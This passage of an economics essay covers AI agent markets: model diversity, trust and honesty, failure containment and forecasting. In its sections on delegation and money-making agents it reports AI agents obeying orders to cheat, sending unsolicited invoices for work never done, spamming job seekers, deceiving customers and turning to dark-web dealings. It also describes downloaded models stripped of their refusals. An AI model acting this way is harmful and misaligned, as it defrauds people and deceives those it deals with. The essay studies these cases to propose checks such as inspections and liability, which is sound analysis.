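Similar agents can find it easier to cooperate. Hadfield and Koh describe work by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz on programs that can read each other's code. In the earlier example, the buyer and seller each earn 3 if both perform and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheat earns 5. If each sends a program that performs when the other program is identical and cheats otherwise, both perform. Neither party can gain by sending a different program, because the other's program would then cheat and leave it with at most 1. The buyer and seller can therefore cooperate in a single deal without courts or reputations.

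In practice, each agent would need proof of the code the other was running, and such a strict rule would end cooperation over even a harmless difference between the two. Sellers could use the same method to enforce a cartel. Without such a rule, similarity guarantees little. In the FRAIL simulations, bank runs occurred even among identical agents.

### Restoring variety

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that developers should build groups of different AI agents rather than ever more capable single models. Such groups, they say, would explore more possibilities, let some members be cautious while others take risks, and keep unpopular ideas alive for longer. For decades, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid, but a few researchers kept working on bacteria and turned out to be right. Singer and Garzino Demo suggest creating variety through more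 randomness in agents' answers, different instructions or roles, and different underlying models. They support their argument with mathematical models and research on human groups, but they did not test groups of AI agents.

In Kohli's tests, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.15 to 2.17 independent ones when given more randomness, reworded instructions or answer options in a different order. Having them reason step by step lowered this to 1.94. Instructions have more effect on open-ended work. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking models to write as a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of variety, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. In *IDEAFix* (2026), prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models' ideas remained alike.

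Using different underlying models helps somewhat more, but a vote among them seldom beats the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote may still help someone who does not know which model is best, since Kohli's panel was right about 4 percentage points more often than its average member.

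For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. A diverse group is therefore most useful where a correct answer is easy to recognize, because then only one member has to find it. Examples include writing software that must pass a test and searching for a cheaper supplier. Chen similarly found that combining models rarely helps without a good way to tell which model to trust on each question.

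Companies also use one model to check another's work, often from a different developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much the different developer helps. If two checkers accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Across 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues trained simple detectors to predict from a model's internal activity whether it represented a claim as true. With one type of detector, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. By the formula, if each checker accepts 20% of false claims, this change reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates at the original correlation would reduce it to 4.2%. The measured reduction was smaller,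 from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of detector the share rose slightly. A company choosing a checker should therefore give more weight to its accuracy than to its model family.

Principals may be the best remaining source of variety. Agents that share a model still receive different instructions and private facts, and one principal may need cash while another is saving for retirement. These differences can keep agents from all acting alike even if they misjudge news in the same way. They help less when principals keep the default settings, or when all principals want the same thing, such as to sell before the price falls.

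Variety among models is an externality. When a firm uses a different model from its competitors, part of the benefit goes to them, because they face less competition for the same applicants or fewer others selling in the same minute. The firm has little reason to choose a model for their sake. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulations, employers collectively did worst when all used the same randomly chosen model and best when each used a recent model from a different company, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models. Accuracy outweighed independence there, and a firm choosing for itself would usually pick the most accurate model too. Public tests could at least show how much variety there is. Kim and colleagues recommend that the organizations that rank models also publish how often pairs of them fail together, which they can calculate from answers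 they already have.

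## Moral sentiments and trust as unpriced supports

Like a firm that runs on a different model from its competitors, an honest trader gives competitors a benefit they don't pay for. Customers who are treated fairly by one shop are more willing to trust the next. Adam Smith and many later writers thought that markets depend on motives like honesty even though prices do not reward them. Human traders bring a conscience to the market, but an AI agent has at most the honesty that its developer trained into it and that its principal leaves in place.

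### Restraint without affection

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), argued that people judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. The spectator lets them run as hard as they can in the race for wealth, but if they knock down a competitor, they violate "fair play" and lose the spectator's sympathy. People who have done serious wrong later see the act as others do and feel remorse, a mixture of shame, grief, pity for the victim and fear of punishment.

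Smith thought that merchants could keep a society going because it is useful to them, without "any mutual love or affection", but that no society could last among people who are always ready to injure one another. He therefore called justice the main pillar of society and kindness only its ornament. By justice he mostly meant leaving other people's lives, property and contractual rights alone. On this view, a market needs restraint more than generosity, and people feel so little for strangers that, without remorse, they would often fail to restrain themselves.

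### What contracts leave out

Suppose a garage charges 80 for a preventive repair that costs it 60 and is worth 100 to the customer. The customer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether the garage did the work, so a garage can save the 60 by billing for a repair it never made. If a share *h* of garages is honest, a customer who picks one at random gains 100*h* − 80 on average. Customers therefore want repairs only if more than 80% of garages are honest. Below that share, honest garages lose their business too. Honesty makes garages do the work when cheating would be more profitable, and customers buy repairs only because they expect enough garages to be honest.

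Inspectors could do part of this job. But an inspector who charged 15 would use up 15 of the 40 that each repair creates, and if inspection cost more than 40, no repair would be worth having. Kenneth Arrow, who helped prove the first welfare theorem, wrote in 1972 that virtually every commercial transaction contains an element of trust. Without trust, people have to pay for other safeguards or give up deals that would benefit both sides.

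The problem extends beyond garages to employment and lending. Bowles (2008), in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, points out that no employer can write an enforceable contract that makes someone work hard and well, and no court can make a penniless borrower repay.

### Whether self-interest would be enough

According to the philosopher David Gauthier, whom Bowles quotes, morality has no application in a perfectly competitive market. If contracts covered everything, each person would bear all the costs of their own actions, and selfish people would trade as well as good ones. Where contracts have gaps, people who share this view rely on courts and reputation to fill them. For example, a garage that hopes to keep a customer for twenty years has a selfish reason to do the work.

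But a garage that cheats loses its reputation only if somebody finds out, and customers who never learn that they paid for nothing will keep coming back. Reputation also does not restrain an owner who is about to retire. Bowles also cites research showing that Americans pay far more tax than would maximize their expected income, and anonymous experiments in which many people follow moral rules at their own expense. Self-interest may explain most honesty in repeated dealings where both sides can see the results, but it does not explain all honesty.

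Granovetter (1985), in *Economic Action and Social Structure*, argued that neither penalties nor general morality adequately explains why people deal honestly. If only penalties kept people honest, everyone would look for clever ways around them. General morality exists, since drivers will hand an attendant $20 for $5 worth of petrol, but it is limited, and some petrol stations demand exact change after dark. Granovetter argued that trust comes mainly from particular relationships. Families in a burning house, for example, do not trample one another as strangers in a burning theatre may. In business, people prefer partners they have dealt with before because they trust their own experience most, because the partner wants to keep their business, and because business ties often become personal.

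Personal ties also make larger frauds possible, because an embezzler must first be trusted with a company's accounts. Diamond merchants seal valuable deals with a handshake, but Granovetter reports that the owner of one diamond company submitted invoices for fictitious sales and, in 1982, arranged the murder of an employee who had cooperated with investigators.

### How incentives can weaken morals

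Fines can weaken people's moral motives, so using both can do harm. When six day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late, parents were late twice as often, apparently because they had come to see lateness as something they could buy. They were still late as often after the centres dropped the fine 12 weeks later.

Bowles describes an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach that shows more clearly what people object to. A student playing an investor sent money to a trustee and said how much the trustee should send back. In one version, the investor could also threaten a fine for sending back less. Trustees returned the least when the investor threatened the fine, and the most when the investor could have threatened it but chose not to. Only a third of investors made that choice, and they earned 50% more than the rest. The threat reduced returns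 by 8% when the investor had asked for an equal split, but by 38% when the investor had asked for most of the gains. Trustees seem to have minded the fine mainly when it served an unfair demand. Investors decided for themselves whether to threaten, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap in earnings.

Incentives weakened moral motives in most of the 41 experiments that Bowles reviewed, but strengthened them in a few. Students at Hokkaido University cooperated more when they knew that others would be punished for not cooperating, even though their own incentives had not changed. Enforcement can therefore support morality by assuring decent people that others will not exploit them.

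The social researcher Richard Titmuss claimed that paying for blood reduces the number of donors and the quality of the blood. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Gifts and exchanges*, Arrow replied that payment was unlikely to reduce anyone's wish to give, but that it did give people with hepatitis a reason to lie about their health. Even if Arrow was right about generosity, payment makes a market depend more on honesty.

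### Delegating the dishonest part

Someone who would be ashamed to lie may feel less ashamed if a machine does it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested this. In one, 597 people played a game with ten private die rolls, each of which paid the reported number in cents. An honest person would earn 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a six would earn 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it.

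| How people made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

People cheated more when they could avoid stating the lie, as when they turned a dial towards profit instead of saying that a two should be reported as a six. Cheating rates were similar in a second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate.

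Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for language models. In the die-roll game, people did not clearly ask for more cheating from machines than from humans. The human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they were paid to comply. The models carried out about 95% of these instructions in the die-roll game and about 60% in a game about evading a tax that went to the Red Cross. Both human agents and models nearly always followed instructions to be honest.

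This difference could close the market for repairs. Suppose customers buy repairs only if at least 80% are honest, and a quarter of garages tell whoever does the job to bill for work they haven't done. If 40% of human employees obey, 90% of repairs are still honest and customers keep buying them. If the garages use AI agents and 95% obey, the owners are no worse than before, but fewer of their orders are refused, so only 76% of repairs are honest and customers stop buying them.

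The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Warnings also helped, and the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the principal's instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity helped less, which is a problem because nobody can write a ban for every way to cheat.

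### Agents told to make money

Some agents have behaved badly without anyone asking them to cheat. Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven AI models $300, a computer, an email address and a way to take payments (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). It told them to make as much money as they could and let them run for up to 72 hours.

An agent running on Qwen 3.8 offered to check the quality of people's software. When email providers blocked its mass mailings, it began to send invoices instead, because the payment company would deliver them. It billed strangers a total of $12,350 for 50 checks that they had not ordered and it had not done. The agent had considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". An agent on Grok 4.5 sent unsolicited invoices totaling $81 and repeatedly emailed job seekers whose addresses it had collected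 from a public forum. The company cancelled all the invoices, and no outside customer paid any of the seven agents.

The Qwen agent could raise the moral question but had a strong reason to answer it wrongly. People rationalize wrongdoing too, but a human salesperson who sent fifty such bills would probably also fear the recipients' anger.

These are single runs that the company itself reported, and the instruction mentioned no limits. The two agents sent all of the unsolicited invoices, which totalled $12,431, and the other five sent none. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier trial in which an agent with a similar instruction lied, sent spam and lost $447 in a day. Such behaviour has also been reported independently, outside trials. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes agents on a platform called iLands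 that did useless tasks and then begged for money.

*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of financial pressure on businesses run by AI agents across 58 simulated runs. The businesses often went bankrupt because the agents coordinated poorly. When the agents lost money, they changed which tools they used to recover it, and they often chose harmful options, such as dealings on the dark web.

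The most direct test of the garage problem is *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), in which GPT-5.1 agents played both customers and experts who knew more than the customers did. The experts were dishonest both by default and when told to maximize their own gain. When each pair dealt only once, experts often set prices at which customers would lose on average, and trade largely broke down. When agents dealt repeatedly, prices fell and customers came back, but fraud remained widespread because customers focused mostly on price. The agents were much less successful at establishing cooperation than people were in similar one-off experiments.

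### Evidence of honest dealing

In the same experiment, experts cheated less when told to care about their customers, but they did not set better prices. Participants in Anthropic's office market rated the Claude agents' deals as fair, and Claude agents became more cooperative in the earlier experiment on sharing resources.

This evidence is encouraging, but it is little help in predicting whether agents would resist temptation. The office agents haggled over household items for people who worked together, so a lie would have gained little and been discovered quickly. Sharing resources is also different from refusing to commit a profitable fraud. Together, the studies suggest that agents' honesty depends heavily on their instructions. Agents given a narrow, decent task mostly behaved well, while several of those told only to make money treated other people as a means to that end.

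### Whether trained honesty would survive competition

The economist David Rose, quoted in Econlib's *Economic Aspects of Trust*, argues that people are trustworthy when dishonesty gives them strong, involuntary feelings of guilt. Guilt is useful to others because people can't turn it off when they have a good opportunity to cheat. Training could have the same effect on an AI agent even if the agent feels nothing. An agent that reliably refuses to send false bills protects customers equally well whether or not it would be ashamed to send them.

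The important difference is that a principal can remove an agent's restraint by rewriting its instructions or switching to a model with weaker restraints, whereas an employer cannot edit an employee's conscience. In a further study by Köbis and colleagues, people who chose among agents based on the agents' past die-roll reports preferred dishonest ones, and they were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Training can also make agents less honest. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among bargaining agents and warns of this risk when developers train agents to maximize financial gain.

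Competition would add to the pressure. At a price of 80, an honest garage earns 20 per repair, and it loses money if it charges less than 60. A garage that does no work earns the full 80, so it can charge 50 and still make a large profit. If customers choose by price, as the GPT-5.1 customers mostly did, the honest garages close.

Honesty is profitable, however, if customers can recognize it. A customer who knows that a garage is honest gains 20 for certain and will go there even if most other garages cheat. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that human conscience can benefit its owner in this way, since people seek out partners whose honesty they can detect. AI agents have one advantage here, because customers can learn something about every copy of a model from their dealings with one. Customers can therefore share the kind of first-hand experience that Granovetter thought people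 value most. But they would also need to know what instructions each copy has, because the same model can be honest for one principal and deceptive for another.

Customers could get some of this information from tests. The benchmark in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) covers both agents ordered to deceive customers and agents that only have a business reason to. A model that lies only when ordered to would be safe with decent principals, and one that refuses such orders would be safe with almost anyone.

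Developers could also train models to refuse dishonest orders. This would work much as a human employee's conscience does, but a principal who wanted to cheat could go to a more permissive developer. Anyone who can download a model can alter it, and two of the models Hollbeck and colleagues tested had been stripped of their trained refusals. Trained honesty is therefore a good substitute for conscience only where principals cannot easily remove it or gain much by doing so. Legal liability for an agent's lies would reduce that gain.

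A marketplace could add penalties of its own, as *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) proposes. An agent will not resent a fine as Fehr and Rockenbach's trustees apparently did. But models learn from human writing, so an agent told about a fine might still see it as the price of lying, the way the parents in Haifa saw theirs as the price of being late. A marketplace could test this by comparing how often agents lie with and without the fine.

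Some checking will be necessary even if nearly all agents turn out to be honest, because people who have stopped checking are easy to cheat. Checking need not cost much. If independent inspectors examined one repair in ten and charged 15 per inspection, the average cost would be 1.5 per repair, and any fine above 600 would make skipping the work unprofitable. The garage's owner would have to pay the fine, because the owner has money to lose and chose the agent.

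## Loose coupling and the containment of failure

Inspections make cheating rarer, but some AI agents will still fail through dishonesty, mistakes or lost connections. The harm each failure does depends on how far it spreads. Two parts of a system are *tightly coupled* if trouble in one quickly causes trouble in the other, and *loosely coupled* if there is slack between them. Older economies had a lot of unplanned slack, and AI agents may remove much of it.

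### The two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) explained the value of slack with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Their watches had about 1,000 parts each, and their customers kept telephoning. Whenever Tempus put down an unfinished watch to answer, it fell apart and he had to start again. Hora joined ten parts into a module that held together, then ten modules into a larger one, then ten of those into a watch, so when he answered a call he lost only his work on the current module.

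If there is a chance *p* of an interruption at each step, joining *k* parts without a break takes on average

[(1 − *p*)⁻ᵏ − 1]/*p*

steps. With *p* at 1%, Tempus completes only about one attempt in 23,000, and an average attempt lasts about 100 steps. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, gives the exact figures. Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps per watch. Hora assembles 111 modules, counting the watch itself, and needs 1,174 steps, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long.

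Simon himself estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to assemble a watch. He based this on the average number of parts each watchmaker loses per interruption, 100 for Tempus and 5 for Hora. But most of Hora's attempts succeed, so he should have compared the average lengths of their attempts, which are about 100 steps for Tempus and 10 for Hora.

The advantage shrinks quickly if interruptions are rarer:

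| Chance of interruption per part | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,257 | 1,174 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1,107 | 1,111 |

Hora has to join the modules as well as the parts, which takes 1,110 steps even if the phone never rings. Modules keep small failures from growing, but they require about 11% more work, which is worthwhile only if failures are common enough.

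The story does not show that modules arise by themselves, since Hora designed them. Simon thought that complex forms could also evolve without a designer, but that they would do so quickly only if some of the intermediate forms happened to be stable. The modular systems we see may be the ones that lasted. Saltzer adds that a technology may be too new for the less modular systems to have been weeded out, and notes that the World Wide Web began with no hierarchy. AI agent ecosystems are younger than the Web was when Saltzer wrote.

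### Walls that buy time

Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts interact strongly within modules and weakly between them. One example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will be about equally warm within hours, though the rooms may still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. Each module therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through their overall state.

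A wall of this kind mostly delays the spread of a failure, which is useful if somebody can act in the meantime. Simon thought economies were nearly decomposable too, because the price of a good depends mainly on the prices of a few others. He made an exception for household spending, which has strong links to most industries.

### Accidents that nobody could foresee

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that tight coupling is most dangerous in complex systems, where small failures can combine in ways no designer expected. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, a dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can at least understand what went wrong. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because somebody else can teach an absent lecturer's class. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators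 could easily have handled any one of four failures on its own, but together the failures melted over half the reactor core.

Perrow called such accidents normal because he thought they would eventually happen however hard people tried to prevent them. Most accidents have simpler causes, though. The same entry attributes the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl to large, avoidable mistakes. A rival school holds that training and a strong commitment to safety can keep even complex, tightly coupled systems reliable.

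Perrow also argues that safeguards such as buffers and substitutes are "fortuitously available" in loosely coupled systems but have to be designed into tightly coupled ones.

### Links that absorb small losses and spread large ones

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) models banks that lend to one another and finds that the size of a shock determines whether dense links make the system more fragile.

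Suppose each of ten banks can lose 10 units before it fails, and one bank fails without repaying its loans from other banks. In a dense network, it borrowed equally from all nine others, while in a network of separate pairs, it borrowed everything from one partner.

| Unpaid debt | Banks that fail in the dense network | Banks that fail in the paired network |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | 2 |
| 108 | 10 | 2 |

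In the dense network, each lender loses 5 and survives if the debt is 45, but loses 12 and fails if it is 108. In the paired network, separation protects the other eight banks, but the partner fails and its depositors bear the rest of the loss.

This reversal depends on how losses pass from one party to another. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast it with related models of supply chains, where firms pass on disruption in proportion to its size. In those models, the density of links makes no difference, and the danger comes from a few firms with far more connections than the rest. AI agents can have both kinds of link, since they may owe each other money and also depend on the same few suppliers.

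### Containers that nobody built

Many of the barriers that contained failures in older economies existed for other reasons. Governments drew borders to mark territory and collect taxes, but separate laws and currencies also slowed the spread of failures. A firm kept its own books and staff, so a clerk's mistake usually stayed in that firm. A rumour travelled no faster than the people or letters that carried it, and a cheque took days to clear, which gave people a chance to notice a problem.

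Limiting connections also has drawbacks. Acemoglu and colleagues compare weakly connected networks to America's old system of local banks, which many states barred from opening branches. A bad harvest could ruin the only bank in a farming town, and thousands of banks failed in the early 1930s. Canada's banks had branches across the country, and none failed in those years.

AI agents keep some of these containers and lose others:

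| Container | What AI agents keep | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Borders | Customs checks, national laws | Differences in how people in each country decide |
| Firms | Separate money and permissions | Separate staff, and often separate systems |
| Distance | Time to move physical goods | Time for news and orders to travel |
| Delay | Waiting periods that somebody sets | Pauses while people read, talk and sleep |

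Limits on money and permissions may be the most useful of these, because an agent that can spend only $500 can lose only $500 of its principal's money, whatever goes wrong. But spending limits don't keep agents running when something they all depend on fails.

### What ties separate agents together

Agents from rival firms may share a model supplier, cloud host, tool interface or memory. Similar models can make the same mistakes, as the earlier comparisons showed, but a failure at a shared supplier can also stop agents that would never have made the same mistakes. APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage* (2026) records that users could not start new runs of OpenAI's Workspace Agents for 9 hours and 42 minutes in November 2026.

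Being able to choose between models does not protect users if the fault is in the interface. On 27 November, chat and agent requests in the coding tool Cursor failed or slowed down for 33 minutes "across all models", according to the official notice quoted in IsAIDownNow's *Cursor outage on 27 November 2026* (2026). Shared memory can also spread errors without any outage. If one agent wrongly records that a customer has closed their account, the billing and delivery agents that read the record will act on it.

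Cloud hosts connect even more organizations. In October, a fault in an underground cable cut the main power supply to a Google data centre in London, disrupting banks, courts and hospitals for about six hours (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*).

A hidden shared host can also make a backup much less useful than it seems. Suppose a firm uses two model suppliers, and each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year. But if half of each supplier's downtime comes from a cloud host they share, both are down at once for about 44 hours a year.

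### A safeguard that spread the failure

On 12 November 2026, a fault at Microsoft disrupted email, the meeting service Teams and the AI assistant Copilot. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that it affected 74 countries. Haranas reports that it lasted more than 24 hours and affected organizations ranging from police departments to OpenAI and Anthropic.

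A July update had introduced a bug that could freeze network servers under heavy load. Microsoft missed it because its tests focused on weaker machines, where the problem was less severe. On the day of the outage, nearly 14% of the servers' capacity was already out of service, Teams traffic had moved onto the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft (2026) wrote that, even together, these conditions would not have disrupted service without the bug. The outage was close to what Perrow called a normal accident.

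When a server froze, the system automatically sent its traffic to healthy servers, which then froze too. At the worst point, within two hours, more than 80% of servers had stopped responding. If traffic stays constant, losing 14% of servers raises the load on each remaining server by 16%, and losing 80% multiplies it by five. Servers that came back online froze again under the waiting traffic.

Moving traffic to other servers is a sensible safeguard when one server breaks, just as dense lending between banks helps when one bank has a small loss. In the Outlook outage, moving traffic spread the failure from server to server. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) also lists a failed containment system among the causes, so a system designed to contain failures may not work when it is needed.

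### How errors travel through groups of agents

People notice an outage quickly, but a false statement can spread while every agent seems to be working normally. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six popular systems for running teams of AI agents and found that a single planted false statement could lead to widespread failure. The teams filtered out unrelated slips well, but agents reused one another's messages, and each repetition made the false statement look better supported.

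Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model much like those used for diseases. Let *β* be the chance that a message from a misled agent misleads its reader, and let *δ* be the chance that a misled agent drops the error in the next round. If every agent reads the messages of *d* others, an error that few agents hold at first will spread when

*βd* > *δ*.

For teams without a central agent, Xie and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.37 and *δ* at 0.025. In a team of five where everyone reads everyone else, *d* is 4 and *βd* is 1.48. Since *δ* is a probability and cannot exceed 1, no amount of later self-correction could stop the error from spreading at first. To prevent that, the agents would have to read fewer messages or believe them less readily.

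To contain the error, Xie and colleagues traced claims back to their origins and checked messages as they passed between agents. This kept the error from prevailing in at least 89% of runs without changing which agents communicated with each other. Their agents were meant to cooperate, so errors would probably spread more slowly between the agents of rival firms, which have less reason to trust one another.

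Some teams also resist errors better than others. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how individual agents amplified, weakened or corrected faulty input. They used these measurements to predict how vulnerable different settings would be across six ways of organizing a team and three underlying models. The average rank correlation between prediction and result was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. Designers may therefore be able to find a team's weak points and put checks there before a serious failure.

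### Permeable and impermeable agent economies

Whether a failure among AI agents spreads to the human economy depends on how separate the agents' markets are from it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) defines a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. A sandbox economy is *permeable* to the extent that it and the human economy affect each other, and *impermeable* to the extent that they do not. People may create one on purpose, or it may emerge as they adopt agents for their own reasons.

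Tomašev and colleagues think that a vast and permeable agent economy is emerging by default. They point out that a fully permeable agent economy is simply one in which agents take part in the existing economy. They assume that this kind of economy is emerging and do not try to prove it, but events since then fit the assumption well. Agents shop in ordinary online stores and trade ordinary shares with their principals' money.

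A crash among agents could spread beyond them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an electricity grid run by many AI systems, where one mistake could cause a widespread blackout.

Agents must be able to affect the outside world to be useful to it, so they can't be completely separated from it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest partial barriers, such as a special currency for agents, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money. Higher-risk sectors could also test agents in a sealed market first. But no single actor controls how permeable the agent economy is. A shop that insisted on the special currency would lose customers to shops that took ordinary payments, so the barrier would require an agreement or a law.

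### What walls cost

Tight connections have benefits. A shared supplier can repair a fault once for everybody, shared memory spares customers from repeating themselves, and fast links let a shop with spare stock help one that has run out. There is a similar trade-off in Perrow's field, where Canadian nuclear reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient.

Firms will pay for some protection. Haranas cites an estimate that a serious outage costs a business $1.85 million an hour on average. But firms have too little reason to protect others. Suppose that a second supplier would cost a firm 3 a year, save it 2 in expected losses and save the businesses that depend on it 5. The second supplier would save 7 in total, but the firm will not pay for it unless those businesses share the cost. In an earlier version of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues found the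 same problem among banks, which considered how their choices affected their immediate creditors but not the rest of the network.

A limit on exposure can preserve most of the benefit of dense links. American rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis restrict how much a large financial firm can have at stake with any single counterparty. If no bank in the ten-bank example could lend more than 9 to any other, the failing bank could have borrowed at most 81 instead of 108, and all nine lenders would survive. The drawback is that the other 27 of lending would not take place.

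A marketplace could set similar limits on how much one AI agent may owe another. But if two borrowers failed together, each lender could lose 18, which is more than it can absorb. Agents that depend on the same supplier could easily fail together, so the marketplace should treat them as a single borrower when it applies the limit.

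## Which prior to hold for a world of many AI agents

Anyone who limits how much AI agents may owe one another has to guess, before many agents have failed, how often they will fail together. Societies face the same problem on a much larger scale when they forecast a world in which agents run by millions of parties do most of the buying, selling and negotiating. Nobody has seen such a world, so any forecast has to begin with a prior, the probability assigned before looking at the particular case. Some writers expect such a world to serve people well by default, as they think markets have, while others expect people to lose control of it.

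### The argument by inheritance

Optimists often reason from the past, though they seldom set out the steps:

1. Past decentralized orders, such as markets, languages and the common law, were mostly benign.
2. They were benign because they met certain conditions, such as secure property and the freedom to leave.
3. AI agent ecosystems will meet those conditions or have substitutes for them.
4. Order among AI agents will therefore probably be benign too.

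A doctor reasons similarly when prescribing a drug because it helped earlier patients. But a careful doctor would ask whether the count includes patients who died, and whether the new patient resembles the earlier ones in whatever made the drug work.

### Lost failures and uncounted people

Orders that collapse early may leave little for historians to find. Suppose half of 100 decentralized orders were benign and half harmful, and historians find evidence of 80% of the benign ones but only 20% of the harmful ones. They would find 40 benign orders and 10 harmful ones, and conclude that 80% were benign when the true figure is 50%. If harmful orders were instead half as likely as benign ones to leave evidence, an observed 80% would correspond to a true figure of 67%.

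Nobody knows the real ratio, and the bias could run the other way. Chroniclers write about panics, feuds and famines more readily than about a pasture that villagers shared for centuries without trouble. The best remedy is to look for failures deliberately, as Elinor Ostrom did when she compared long-lasting commons with ones that had failed, including two Turkish fisheries. This remedy cannot work for the worst case, because an order that destroyed humanity would have left no historians. The lack of any example is therefore weak evidence that the risk is small.

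The share of orders that are benign also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. If an order gives 60 people a gain of 5 each and 40 others a loss of 10 each, the 60 may sincerely call it a success, even though the net loss is 100. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that markets have supported many exchanges that people now find repugnant, and that human trafficking continues because there is demand for it. In a world of many AI agents, people with no agent or a weak one are the most likely to be left out of the count.

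These doubts do not overturn the optimists' first premise. Incomes and life expectancy rose enormously in societies that combined markets with courts and elected governments, and that rise is hard to attribute to gaps in the evidence. But those societies were only partly decentralized, so they are better evidence for markets under good government than for undesigned order in general.

### Whether the conditions work only as a set

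Prosperous societies tended to have most of the conditions at once, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered. It is also unclear whether an order needs all of them to be benign. Suppose there are nine conditions, and an AI agent ecosystem has an independent 90% chance of meeting each. It then has about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of meeting all nine. If any one condition can be missing without harm, the ecosystem needs to meet only eight, and the chance rises to about 77%.

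History contains examples of both relationships. Merchants' letters partly substituted for courts, and deposit insurance made it less important for depositors to stay calm. But the freedom to leave does little for customers who cannot tell good service from bad, and profit and loss select the wrong firms if prices are wrong. Supplying one missing condition can even do harm, as competition did with the polluting factory.

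The conditions are probably not independent either. If most agents run on a few models, a single update could weaken their honesty, make their mistakes more alike and suddenly change their customs. This dependence makes it more likely that all nine conditions hold together, but also that several fail together, and a society that can cope with losing one condition may not cope with losing several at once.

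### Cheap bargaining

The argument by inheritance implies only that AI agents will do about as well as people have. Seb Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that they could do much better. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Krier thinks markets have failed to deal with pollution, noise and ugly buildings mainly because it was too hard for the people affected to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them. The Coase theorem implies that people could solve such problems by bargaining if rights were clear and bargaining were easy.

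In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck approaches a street where a child with asthma lives. The residents' agents name a price for letting it through, and the truck's agent compares this price with the cost of a detour. If the residents ask for $5, the truck goes around when the detour costs $3 and pays them when it costs $8. Agents could also organize people who are now too scattered to bargain, such as 10,000 residents who want a common price for a factory's emissions. Governments could give poorer people vouchers for agents.

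Easy communication does not remove every obstacle to a deal. A developer who needs every homeowner's consent may meet one who demands an absurd price. To remove the gain from exaggerating, Krier suggests a club in which homeowners privately state the least they would accept and all receive the same price. This works for most members, but the one who names the highest figure can still gain by exaggerating. Suppose three homeowners would accept 10, 20 and 30, and the project is worth 150 to the developer. A price of 30 each satisfies everyone. If the third homeowner claims to need 45, the developer pays 135 in total and still makes a profit, and the third homeowner receives an extra 15.

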